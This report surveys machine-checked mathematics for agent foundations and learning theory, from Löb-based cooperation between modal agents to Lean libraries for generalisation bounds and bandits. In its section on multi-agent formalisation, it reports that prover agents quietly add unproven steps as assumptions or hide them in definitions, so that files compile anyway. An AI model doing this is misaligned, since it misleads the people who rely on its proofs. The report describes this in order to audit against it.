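It looks as if each bot might wait for the other forever, or as if mutual defection would be just as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem rules this out:

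1. T proves (p ∧ q) → p, which is a tautology. By D1 and D2, it also proves □(p ∧ q) → □p.
2. In the same way, T proves □(p ∧ q) → □q.
3. The definitions turn □q into p and □p into q, so T proves □(p ∧ q) → (p ∧ q).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves p ∧ q.

T therefore proves q. The first FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the second finds a proof of p and also cooperates. The argument does not require T's theorems to be true, because a FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof.

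Researchers outside agent foundations use this result too. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives it for two copies of the same program, where one sentence p satisfying p ↔ □p is enough.

### A bot that always defects

DefectBot defects against everyone, so "DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent to ⊥. When FairBot plays against it, we get

$$p \leftrightarrow \Box\bot.$$

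FairBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot exactly when T proves a contradiction. We expect FairBot to defect, but T cannot prove this if T is consistent, because ¬p is equivalent to T's own consistency. GL can't prove it either. To conclude that FairBot defects, we have to assume, outside T, that T is consistent. Other matches require soundness, the stronger assumption that everything T proves is true.

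A model of GL is a finite set of worlds with arrows between them. The arrows never form a loop, and if arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, another leads from x to z. The formula □A is true at a world if A is true at every world its arrows lead to. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model.

A formula without letters depends only on a world's rank, the length of the longest chain of arrows starting there. At rank 0 there are no arrows, so □A is true for every A, even for ⊥. This gives the following actions, with C for "cooperates" and D for "defects":

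| Match | Cooperates if | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | always | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | □⊥ | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | □□⊥ | C | C | D | D |

GL can prove which action a bot takes only if the action is the same throughout the row. If T is sound, the bot's real action is the one the row settles on. The logic S adds □A → A to GL for every formula A, and Solovay's second completeness theorem states that, if T is sound, S proves exactly the formulas whose realizations are all true. S proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because □⊥ → ⊥ is one of the added axioms. However, S has to drop the rule that infers □A from A, because otherwise it could infer □(□⊥ → ⊥), get □⊥ from Löb's axiom, and then prove ⊥.

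PrudentBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Its purpose is to exploit CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, while still cooperating with FairBot. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and in this proof it may assume that T is consistent. If d means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", PrudentBot's rule is

$$p \leftrightarrow \Box q \land \Box(\neg\Box\bot \to \neg d).$$

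For FairBot, d is □⊥, so the second condition is □ applied to a tautology and always holds. That leaves p ↔ □q, and the earlier argument gives mutual cooperation. Without the extra assumption, PrudentBot would need T to prove T's own consistency, so it would defect against FairBot.

For CooperateBot, d is always true, so the second condition reduces to □□⊥. Soundness rules this out, because a sound theory never proves □⊥, but consistency does not. PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves □⊥, so a PrudentBot that used it would cooperate with CooperateBot.

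PrudentBot's extra test is hard to avoid. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also proves that a modal agent that does not check how its opponent treats third parties can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

### The Lean library for provability logic

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026), Saitou and Noguchi, who run the Formalized Formal Logic project, describe a Lean development that contains nearly everything these arguments use. The proofs of both incompleteness theorems became sorry-free on 4 September 2024, and Solovay's theorem followed on 6 April 2025. These mechanisations contained no AI-generated code until then. The project's main library, *Foundation*, also covers Löb's theorem, Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, and the undecidability of first-order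 logic.

People have mechanised versions of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem since 1986. But as far as Saitou and Noguchi know, nobody before them had fully mechanised both incompleteness theorems inside arithmetic, or mechanised Solovay's theorem. Russell O'Connor took several facts needed for the second incompleteness theorem as axioms, and Lawrence Paulson proved it for a theory of finite sets instead of numbers.

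The second theorem is laborious because facts about T's proofs must be proved in T itself. A direct approach would involve writing proofs in a formal system inside another formal system inside Lean. Saitou and Noguchi mostly avoid this by showing that a statement holds in every model of a weak theory of arithmetic, which implies that the theory proves it. They still had to choose how to encode formulas as numbers, and there is no standard encoding. Even defining exponentiation takes work, because the language of arithmetic has only addition and multiplication.

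Users can ignore most of these details because the library states Löb's theorem for any provability predicate that satisfies D1 to D3, in any theory that allows the diagonal construction. It separately proves that the standard predicate satisfies D1 to D3. An AI prover could therefore mechanise the argument for two FairBots by citing Löb's theorem and working through the four steps above.

The library also includes a proof by Saitou and Noguchi of part of PA's soundness. They show that if PA proves a sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property", then the sentence is true. Every sentence of the form □A is included. This is enough for both matches above that needed an assumption about T. Lean can prove this result because its logic is much stronger than PA, so we trust Lean instead of assuming that PA is sound.

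#### A definition that looks right

The same library contains a good example of how a researcher's own definition could fail. Suppose the researcher defines "T proves A" as "T has a proof of A, and no proof of ¬A with an equal or smaller code number". J. Barkley Rosser introduced a definition of this kind. If T is consistent, the extra condition excludes nothing, so the definition applies to exactly the same sentences as the standard one, and a researcher who tested it on examples would find no difference.

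But with Rosser's predicate, T can prove its own consistency, because it has a proof of ¬⊥ and can check that none of the finitely many shorter candidates proves ⊥. T can then prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which it cannot do under the standard definition of provability. The argument that two FairBots cooperate also fails, because Rosser's predicate cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. Trying to prove each derivability condition as a lemma would reveal the problem, but no number of examples would.

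#### What Claude added

After the three main theorems were finished, Saitou and Noguchi began using Claude for other parts of the project. They explain in an appendix that a human author first chooses the proof strategy and writes the formal statements, then leaves the proofs to Claude with suggestions on how to proceed, for example by induction on the structure of a formula. In a paper, an author would work out a few typical cases of such an induction and leave the others to the reader, but Lean requires all of them. Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in spending a person's time on the remaining cases.

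This helped most with a theorem that classifies the logics that can arise when one theory reasons about what another can prove. Noguchi reports that this theorem and a reorganisation of all the provability-logic code took about three weeks of actual work, which he considers a substantial gain. There is no comparison with the time it would have taken without Claude.

In a more ambitious test, Saitou and Noguchi had a language model mechanise a proof that PA cannot prove that Goodstein sequences terminate. These sequences can grow enormously, but they always reach zero. The code has no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but people are still checking its definitions and statements, so Saitou and Noguchi do not count it among their results. This is probably the most useful part of the appendix for anyone who plans to let a prover build missing library pieces, because people still had to check the definitions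 even though the proofs needed no human checking.

#### What is missing

Some statements in the development, including uniform arithmetical completeness, still end in `sorry`. For each formula that GL does not prove, Solovay's theorem gives a realization under which PA does not prove the formula's translation, but different formulas may need different realizations. The uniform version gives one realization that works for all of them.

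This gap matters less for modal agents. The fixpoint theorem turns the actions of FairBot, PrudentBot and similar agents into formulas without propositional letters, such as □⊥. Such a formula has only one translation into arithmetic, so Solovay's original theorem is enough.

The lack of partial truth definitions is more serious. Tarski's theorem rules out an arithmetical formula that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but such formulas exist for sentences of limited complexity. Several results about reflection principles, which are axioms of the form □A → A, depend on these partial definitions. Saitou and Noguchi also list reflection principles among the tools their development still lacks. These principles express trust in a theory, so somebody working on the tiling problem would probably run into this gap early.

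The library also has a proof-search algorithm for GL. Saitou and Noguchi proved in Lean that the search always ends, but their method prevents it from running in practice, so nobody can use it as a tactic. For the fixpoint theorem, Lean can compute the solution D from a proof in GL, but a person or an AI prover has to supply that proof. Working out the actions of two new modal agents in Lean is therefore still a small project.

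### A procedure that runs in HOL Light

In *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light*, Maggesi and Perini Brogi (2022) built a working procedure that takes a modal formula and returns either a HOL Light theorem that GL proves the formula or the information needed to build a countermodel. They tested it on 56 lemmas they had previously proved by hand, and it proved them all in about 3.5 seconds. It also proved GL's version of the second incompleteness theorem.

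The procedure assumes that the formula is false at some world and works out what this implies about the worlds reachable from it. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, the formula holds. If not, the remaining possibility describes a countermodel. By Löb's theorem, when □A is false at a world, the procedure can choose a reachable world where A is false but □A is true, which keeps the search from continuing forever.

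The match between two FairBots becomes the formula

$$\boxdot(p \leftrightarrow \Box q) \land \boxdot(q \leftrightarrow \Box p) \to p \land q,$$

where ⊡A is short for A ∧ □A. GL proves this, so the procedure should find a proof. If we give it ⊡(p ↔ □⊥) → ¬p, the claim that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it should instead report a countermodel. A single world with no arrows, where p is true, is enough.

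The procedure's proofs are more reliable than its countermodels, because HOL Light's kernel checks every proof. When the procedure reports a countermodel, we rely on a pen-and-paper proof that the search is complete and on the code that implements the search, though a person can easily check a small countermodel. Maggesi and Perini Brogi planned to add a check of the countermodels but had not done so. They also call the prototype slightly naive about efficiency, and large tournaments between complicated agents may be too slow.

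HOL Light theorems do not transfer to Lean automatically, but a researcher can use the procedure to quickly check whether a claim is true, and ask an AI prover for a Lean proof only if it is.

### Computability

Computability theory studies what programs can do when time and memory are unlimited. Mathlib's treatment of it is based on work Mario Carneiro published in 2019. He built the computable functions on whole numbers from a few basic ones by composition, recursion and unlimited search. They are called partial recursive functions because a search may never end, which leaves the function without a value. His development includes a universal function, which can compute any of the others, and a proof that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

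It also includes Rice's theorem, which is relevant to open-source games. According to this theorem, no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of arbitrary programs, so no bot can read every possible opponent's code and correctly predict whether that opponent will cooperate. FairBot avoids this problem because it cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it doesn't have to be right about every opponent.

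The Lean developments share a definition of computability, which Saitou and Noguchi take from mathlib and use to prove that no program can decide which sentences a suitable theory of arithmetic proves. But showing that a particular function is computable can be tedious. You have to build it from Carneiro's basic functions or from others already known to be computable, because Lean also lets you define functions that no program can compute. Much of this is the kind of routine work that AI provers do well.

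Rocq has a large library of undecidability proofs. Most are reductions, which show that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is known to be unsolvable. Saitou and Noguchi cite one by Kirst and Hermes, who proved that arithmetic is undecidable by starting from Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions. Rocq is convenient for reductions because every function you can define in its basic constructive logic is computable, so you don't need to describe a machine. A researcher who wants to show that a question about agents is undecidable may find a suitable starting problem in this library, even if the final proof will be in Lean.

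### Limits on time and proof length

FairBot as described is not quite a program. Against DefectBot, it searches forever for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it never defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* studies a version called FairBot$_k$, which defects if it finds no such proof up to a length set by k.

Reasoning about this agent requires a new, bounded version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length. Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a longer proof, and so does turning a proof of A into a proof that A is provable. The ordinary argument uses D1, D2 and D3 several times, so with a fixed limit the final proof might be too long for the bots to find.

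Saitou and Noguchi have mechanised some of what this requires. Their library defines what it means for a sentence to have a proof whose code number is below a given bound. For each bound, it constructs a sentence equivalent to "I have no proof with a code below this bound". The sentence is true, and T proves it, but only by a proof whose code is above the bound. In one fast-growing family of bounds, the values at 2, 3 and 4 are 16, $2^{256}$ and $2^{2^{65536}}$. Since a proof of n characters has a code of roughly $2^n$, the sentence for 4 has no proof shorter than about $2^{65536}$ characters. Saitou and Noguchi call such results a first step towards a theory of feasible proofs, and they do not report a bounded version of Löb's theorem.

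#### Polynomial time

Carneiro's functions have no running times, so they can't be used to state that a program is efficient. The definition of a logical inductor and the no-coincidence conjecture both refer to polynomial time. mathlib defines polynomial-time computation using Turing machines, but researchers also need lemmas about it, such as that running one polynomial-time program on the output of another still takes polynomial time. A team should check which of these lemmas exist before it promises a theorem about efficient traders.

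#### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish mechanised the basic theory in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, and published it in 2021. They proved that no program can compute this complexity, and that changing the programming language changes it by at most a constant. They also proved the Kraft inequality. If no program in a set is the beginning of another, then

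$$\sum_{p} 2^{-|p|} \le 1,$$

where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. For the three programs 0, 10 and 11, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. The inequality lets us treat $2^{-|p|}$ as a probability, so that shorter programs get more weight.

Solomonoff induction uses these weights to predict data. It considers every program whose output begins with the data so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Many proposals in agent foundations start from this predictor or a variation on it. Mechanising it on top of Catt and Norrish's work would also require machines that keep producing output forever, probabilities on infinite sequences, and a proof that the predictor does nearly as well as any computable one. Some of this may already exist in some proof assistant, so a search should come first. If the pieces exist only in HOL4, an AI prover could try to port them to Lean, using the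 HOL4 proofs as a guide. A person would still have to compare the definitions, because small differences in what counts as a program can change which theorems hold.

### What each result needs

Results about modal agents with unlimited proof search are currently the easiest to mechanise. The agents still need to be defined in Lean, but the definitions are short.

| Result | Library pieces | What is available |
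|---|---|---|
| Two FairBots cooperate | D1 to D3, Löb's theorem | All in Lean |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | Consistency of the theory | In Lean for PA |
| PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot | The theory never proves its own inconsistency | In Lean for PA |
| Actions of any two modal agents | Fixpoint theorem, decision procedure for GL | Fixpoint theorem in Lean, with GL proofs entered by hand; working decision procedure in HOL Light |
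| Agents that trust their successors (tiling) | Löb's theorem, reflection principles, partial truth definitions | Löb's theorem in Lean; Saitou and Noguchi lack the other two |
| Bounded FairBots cooperate | Bounded provability, bounded Löb's theorem | Bounded provability in Lean; Saitou and Noguchi report no bounded Löb's theorem |
| No bot can predict every opponent | Rice's theorem | In mathlib |
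| No-coincidence conjecture (statement only) | Reversible circuits, polynomial time | Definition of polynomial time in mathlib; check for circuits and supporting lemmas |
| Properties of logical inductors | Provability, polynomial time, limits of prices | Provability in Lean; check for lemmas on polynomial time |
| Solomonoff induction predicts well | Kraft inequality, universal machines, probabilities on infinite sequences | Kraft inequality in HOL4; check for the rest |

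## Checking the libraries for learning theory and probability

Results about what a learner can guarantee use probability, so they need different parts of the libraries than results about modal agents do. Lean has gained much of the necessary mathematics since 2025, partly because AI agents now write many of the proofs. Coverage is good for learners that receive independent samples but more limited for learners that act. There seems to be no machine-checked theory of infra-Bayesian or universal agents.

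### What a generalisation bound claims

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's average loss on its training data can be from its expected loss on new data from the same source. The learner picks a model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model it could have picked. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent samples, and let $F$ be a class of loss functions with values between $-b$ and $b$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

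$$\sup_{f \in F}\left|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n f(x_k) - \mathbb{E}f(x)\right| \;\le\; 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(F) + b\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number $\mathfrak{R}_n(F)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit random noise.

Suppose a model scores an input $x$ by $\langle w, x\rangle$, where $w$ and $x$ are vectors of length at most 1. The correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the loss is $-y\langle w, x\rangle$. For this class, the Rademacher complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.02 + 0.0245, or about 0.045. If the training loss is −0.6, we can be 95% confident that the expected loss on new data is between −0.645 and −0.555. The bound does not cover data from a different source, the case that worries AISI.

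The proof has four parts, and each needs something from a library:

1. **Measure theory** assigns probabilities to whole samples. It also has to show that the largest gap, on the left of the formula, is a quantity with a well-defined expected value.
2. **Symmetrisation** compares the sample with an imaginary second one. Swapping a data point between the two samples changes no probabilities, so we can give each difference a random sign. This brings in the Rademacher complexity.
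3. **A complexity bound** limits how well the class fits random signs. In the example, the best fit is the length of the average of $n$ vectors with random signs. The cross terms cancel, so its mean square is at most $1/n$.
4. **A concentration inequality** shows that the gap is rarely far from its expected value. McDiarmid's inequality applies because changing one data point moves the gap by at most $2b/n$.

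More complicated classes also need covering numbers. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover the class. Dudley's theorem bounds the complexity of the class by an integral of $\sqrt{\log N(\varepsilon)}$. For a ball of radius 1 in ten dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the covering number is at most $21^{10}$, about 17 trillion, but the logarithm of that bound is only about 30.

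### Rademacher complexity and VC dimension

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalised all of this, including the linear example and a version of Dudley's theorem. Bagnall and Stewart had proved a bound in Rocq in 2019, but only for finite classes, so their result doesn't cover even the linear example, which allows infinitely many choices of $w$.

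The first part of the proof is harder for infinite classes because the largest value over uncountably many functions may not be measurable, in which case it has no expected value. Textbooks usually skip this problem. Sonoda and colleagues solved it for classes where a countable set of parameters comes arbitrarily close to every other parameter and the loss changes continuously with the parameter. The largest value over the countable set then equals the largest value over the whole class. They also had to show that the expected loss is continuous, and they could not find the exact conditions for this stated together in any standard text.

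The project took more than two years of mostly manual work. Early language models wrote code for the previous version of Lean and were of little use. From mid-2025, models could handle tedious steps such as converting between types of numbers, but they could not reliably construct full proofs. Much of the code only proves that integrals exist, because Lean requires a new proof of this after each algebraic step under an integral sign.

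The usual measure of complexity for a class of yes-or-no classifiers is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A class with finite VC dimension is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, meaning that enough data almost always gives a nearly correct classifier, whatever the data source. This theorem has a measurability condition, which Gupta (2026) examined in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, with the main results mechanised in Lean.

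Gupta's example shows that the problem can occur. Each classifier answers yes to a single number $a$ from a fixed set $A$. In the simplest case, with one training point and one new point, some classifier does worse on the new point exactly when the new point is in $A$ and differs from the training point. Other recent work states the theorem for Borel sets, but if $A$ is irregular enough, this event is not a Borel set. It still has a well-defined probability, which is all the proof needs. Lean has separate names for the two conditions, so Gupta had to choose one and rework part of the proof to fit it.

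### Thirty thousand lines with Claude Code

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) built a much larger library for empirical process theory, the general theory behind bounds like the one above. The library has about 30,000 lines, with no `sorry` and no added axioms, and covers concentration for functions of normally distributed data, a more general form of Dudley's theorem, and error bounds for linear regression. People studied mathlib, planned the proofs and split them into lemmas, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, wrote the Lean. This took about 500 hours of supervised work.

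The agent failed about 70% of the time on first attempts with loose instructions. The failure rate dropped to about 15% when people gave it a document with the exact Lean statement, the names of useful lemmas, a step-by-step plan and a list of things it must not do. Repeating a failed attempt with the same document almost never helped. One proof needed four versions because it used Fatou's lemma, which requires nonnegative functions, and $t \log t$ is negative between 0 and 1. The agent succeeded once the document explained how to shift the function upwards first.

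Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much help the agent needed for each definition and theorem:

| What people supplied | Share of the library |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the task | 15% |
| A sketch of the proof | 30% |
| A full proof in ordinary language | 40% |
| Direct intervention, for example to correct a statement | 15% |

In three cases the agent was trying to prove a false lemma. One lemma used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which works if the curve only rises or only falls, but this curve both rose and fell. Each time, the agent left a `sorry` and proposed increasingly large rewrites. People found the errors by constructing counterexamples, after several rounds of checking by the AI had missed them. Zhang and colleagues now treat a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement.

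The five hundred hours and the two years are only loosely comparable, because the two libraries cover different material and the second team had better models. Sonoda and colleagues also report that the newer library started with a small amount of existing Lean code, some of it their own, although *AI4SLT* describes the library as built from scratch.

#### Assumptions and constants

Textbook versions of Dudley's theorem often omit some assumptions or hide the constant. The Lean version explicitly assumes that finitely many balls cover the class at every scale, that the random quantities vary continuously across the class, that certain exponential averages exist, and that the integral is finite. Its constant is $12\sqrt2$, about 17. Users who want a numerical bound need both the assumptions and the constant.

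The regression theorem shows that a constant can also go wrong in Lean. It is meant to say that least squares has an error of at most $C_1\sigma^2 r/n$ with probability at least $1 - e^{-C_2 r}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $r$ is the rank of the data matrix. Readers will assume that $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the same for every problem. But the Lean statement printed in the paper first fixes $n$, the data and the estimator, and only then claims that suitable constants exist:

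$$\text{for every } n \text{ and every data set, there are } C_1, C_2 > 0 \text{ such that } \dots$$

Taken literally, this statement is very weak. For any one problem we can choose $C_1$ so large that the bound holds with the required probability, even for a bad estimator, so the statement does not imply that the error falls as $n$ grows. The proof probably yields fixed constants, in which case moving "there are $C_1, C_2$" to the front fixes the statement. We could not have found this problem by running the kernel or reading the list of axioms.

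### Assumptions that agents add

Asymptotic statistics studies what happens to estimates as the amount of data grows without limit. Its textbooks are harder to formalise because a phrase such as "the integral converges" can have several meanings, and a Lean statement must specify one. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, used a manager agent and seven types of specialist agent to build a Lean library around five central theorems. The specialists plan proofs, write the skeleton, search mathlib, prove lemmas, review the results, merge them and audit the assumptions.

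The audit exists because an agent that cannot prove a step may quietly turn it into an assumption. For example, a proof that an estimate is approximately normal usually has to show that a leftover term vanishes. If the agent instead adds this to the theorem's assumptions, the file compiles without a `sorry`. `#print axioms` does not reveal the change either, because it lists axioms, not a theorem's assumptions. Wei and colleagues call this "hypothesis laundering". They call it "definition drift" when the agent hides the missing step inside a definition.

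The auditing agent rejects an assumption unless it can find a matching passage in a standard textbook or explain why Lean requires the assumption. People also audited the proofs. Checking assumptions against a text would suit theories that have an established one, such as logical induction, but it offers less protection for a new definition of agency, which has no such text.

Assuming a result can also be legitimate. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) comes with about 4,500 lines of Lean that depend only on the three standard axioms. One lemma in the lower bound comes from earlier work, and the Lean version takes what it needs from that lemma as a hypothesis. A reader has to check the theorem statement to see this assumption.

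Researchers can now use the same libraries to check their own papers. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that searches mathlib and several statistics and learning-theory libraries, including the one by Sonoda and colleagues, before it builds anything new. Its developers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, about the effect of a treatment on extreme events, five of the seven results were false as printed. The system found an example where a formula in the paper gives 3/2 for an effect of 3/4, because the proof used an independence assumption that the paper did not make. The developers weakened the results, and all seven now have Lean proofs. Three papers from one group are too few to estimate a general error rate, but alignment theory receives less scrutiny than most published statistics and may contain similar gaps.

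### Learners that act

In online learning, data arrive one item at a time and may come from an adversary. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make. For example, suppose a hidden cut divides seven points on a line, with points to its left labelled 0 and points to its right labelled 1. There are eight possible cuts. A learner that predicts with the majority of the remaining cuts eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most three mistakes. An adversary can force all three by always asking about the middle point among those whose labels are still unknown.

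*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) calculates this number exactly for intervals and unions of intervals, and checks the formulas in Lean. Its survey found no earlier machine-checked exact value of such a dimension for a natural class. Merten and colleagues verified the multiplicative-weights algorithm in Rocq in 2018. This algorithm keeps a weight for each option and lowers the weights of options that do badly. Its regret grows like $\sqrt T$.

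Bandit problems have the added difficulty that the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. *Bandit algorithms in Lean* (Degenne and Rauber) proves regret bounds for two standard methods. Explore-Then-Commit tries every option a fixed number of times and then sticks with the one that did best. UCB always picks the option with the highest plausible reward given the data so far. These results are the first contents of Lean Machine Learning, a community library with a public list of planned additions. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies UCB in Isabelle.

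The bandit library's definitions may be more useful for alignment theory than its bounds, because they cover any algorithm that chooses actions step by step and any environment that responds at random. *LeanBandits* (Degenne and Rauber) uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to extend the probabilities of individual steps to infinite histories of the interaction. Marion added this theorem to mathlib (*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, 2025), and Isabelle already had it.

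In reinforcement learning, actions also change the state of the environment. Most early work in Rocq and Isabelle covered planning algorithms that are given a model of the environment and use no random data. Q-learning instead estimates the long-term value of each action from experience. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Shangtong Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that these estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 when there are finitely many states and actions. It also proves a similar result for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of each state.

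Zhang had never used Lean before and finished in three months of part-time work. Gemini and ChatGPT explained the language, found lemmas in mathlib and proved some small ones. In November 2025 Zhang judged that models could not reliably translate theorem statements or design an extensible framework. Most of the projects above came later, and they suggest that models have improved more at writing proofs than at writing statements.

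| Topic | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bounds | Rademacher complexity, Dudley's theorem, regression | — | Finite classes |
| PAC learning | Finite VC dimension, multiclass bounds | No-free-lunch theorem | — |
| Online learning | Exact Littlestone dimensions | — | Multiplicative weights |
| Bandits | Explore-Then-Commit, UCB | UCB | — |
| Reinforcement learning | Q-learning, linear temporal-difference learning | Planning, stochastic approximation | Planning, stochastic approximation |

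A dash does not rule out work in a less visible repository, so it is still worth searching before building something new.

### Regret when mistakes are permanent

Zhang's theorem on linear temporal-difference learning assumes that the learner can eventually get from any state to any other. This excludes the environments that matter most for safety, where an action can do permanent damage.

The usual definition of regret also fails there. For example, a machine might have a good button that causes no loss and a bad button that breaks the machine, so that every press from then on, including that one, causes a loss of 1. An agent that presses the bad button first loses 10,000 over 10,000 rounds, but would have lost nothing by always pressing the good one. Its ordinary regret is only 1, because ordinary regret assumes the machine would still have been broken in the last 9,999 rounds, when either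 button causes a loss of 1.

*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the comparison we want here. Each alternative strategy faces the consequences of its own earlier actions, so the regret in the example is 10,000. The paper studies language-model agents that save lessons from past tasks, and all thirteen of its numbered results have Lean proofs.

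Their main theorem starts from an exponential-weights algorithm, a relative of multiplicative weights, whose regret is at most

$$\frac{C}{\eta} + \frac{\eta V}{2},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $C$ measures how complicated the comparison strategy is, and $V$ measures the uncertainty in the feedback. With ten fixed options, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, $C$ is $\log 10$ and $V$ is at most 100,000. The best $\eta$ then gives a bound of about 679, or 0.07 per round. The theorem adds further terms for the differences between this algorithm and the real agent.

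Li and colleagues assume limits on these differences, and anyone applying the theorem has to show that a given agent satisfies them. They do this for one example, so the theorem is not vacuous. One of the added terms depends on how strongly past choices affect later losses. For the broken machine, this effect lasts for all remaining rounds, so the bound would probably be useless.

If a learner must press a button at once without knowing which one is bad, then however it chooses, it will break some version of the machine at least half the time. A regret theorem therefore has to exclude such traps, give the agent an adviser or a warning, or lower the standard of comparison. These options lead to different theories of safe learning, and a prover can't be used to decide between them.

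### One infra-Bayesian theorem, piece by piece

In the simplest form of infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a set $\Phi$ of possible environments, and the regret of a policy $\pi$ compares worst cases:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Phi) = \sup_{\pi'} \inf_{\mu\in\Phi} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}[U] \;-\; \inf_{\mu\in\Phi} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is the total payoff. A natural first goal would be a theorem that, given finitely many hypotheses, some policy has an average regret per round that shrinks to zero whichever hypothesis is true.

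The worst-case expectation looks easy to define:

```lean
noncomputable def worstCase (Φ : Set (Measure Ω)) (U : Ω → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  ⨅ μ ∈ Φ, ∫ ω, U ω ∂μ
```

This definition is wrong. If $\Phi$ contains one probability measure and the payoff is always 5, the worst case should be 5, but here it is 0. The notation takes the infimum over all measures, and for each one outside $\Phi$, it uses the infimum of an empty set of real numbers, which Lean defines as 0. Taking the infimum of the set of expected payoffs under measures in $\Phi$ fixes this, and a lemma about constant payoffs would have caught the error.

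Updating on evidence is harder. Suppose an urn has 30 red balls and 60 others, each black or yellow in an unknown ratio. One ball is drawn, and you win a dollar if it is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and can still win the dollar by correctly betting on red or black. Planning to bet on black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the ratio, while planning to bet on red might win with probability only 1/3, so you plan to bet on black because it has the better worst-case chance. But if you then learn that the ball is not yellow and update the probabilities for each possible ratio in the ordinary way, the worst-case chance of red is 1/3 and that of black is 0, so you switch to red and abandon the better plan. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by also keeping track of what the agent would have won in the case the evidence ruled out.

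| Piece | What exists | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of histories, for one environment and one policy | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in mathlib | Routine |
| Sets of environments and worst-case expectations | Measures and infima in mathlib | Routine, with sanity-check lemmas |
| Concentration when each round depends on earlier ones | Azuma–Hoeffding inequality in mathlib | Routine |
| What counts as a hypothesis | Nothing found | Design choice: ordinary probabilities only, or also measures with a total below 1 |
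| Updating on evidence | Ordinary conditional probability | Design choice: which update rule to use |
| Permanent mistakes | Nothing found | Design choice: which environments to allow |
| Definition of regret | Li and colleagues' version for single environments | Design choice: what the comparison strategy may know |
| Proof that one policy learns every hypothesis | Nothing found | Work for a prover once people have made the choices above |

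A group that already accepts one published version of the theory could adopt its choices and start on the proof. Otherwise, people have to make decisions about four of the eight pieces before there is a theorem to prove.

### Universal agents

A universal agent uses Solomonoff induction to predict its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Suppose three programs have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The first prints 0, the second prints 1 and the third prints nothing. The next symbol is 0 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 belongs to neither. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure.

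The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem in mathlib requires probabilities that add up to exactly 1. We can meet this condition by rescaling the probabilities, here to 2/3 and 1/3, or by adding an extra outcome, "the environment has stopped", with the missing 1/4. Both are routine to write in Lean, but they describe different agents. The second agent also needs a reward for the stopped environment, usually zero. If all other rewards are between 0 and 1, the agent has an incentive to keep the environment running. If we subtract 1 from those other rewards, which makes no difference in most decision problems with a fixed length, stopping becomes the best possible outcome, so the agent will try to cause it.

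## Writing definitions and theorem statements that mean what was intended

Lean accepts either definition of a universal agent, the one that rescales the missing probability or the one that adds a "stopped" outcome. It would also accept one that doesn't describe any agent anyone had in mind. The kernel can't check a definition against what the author meant, because the file doesn't record that.

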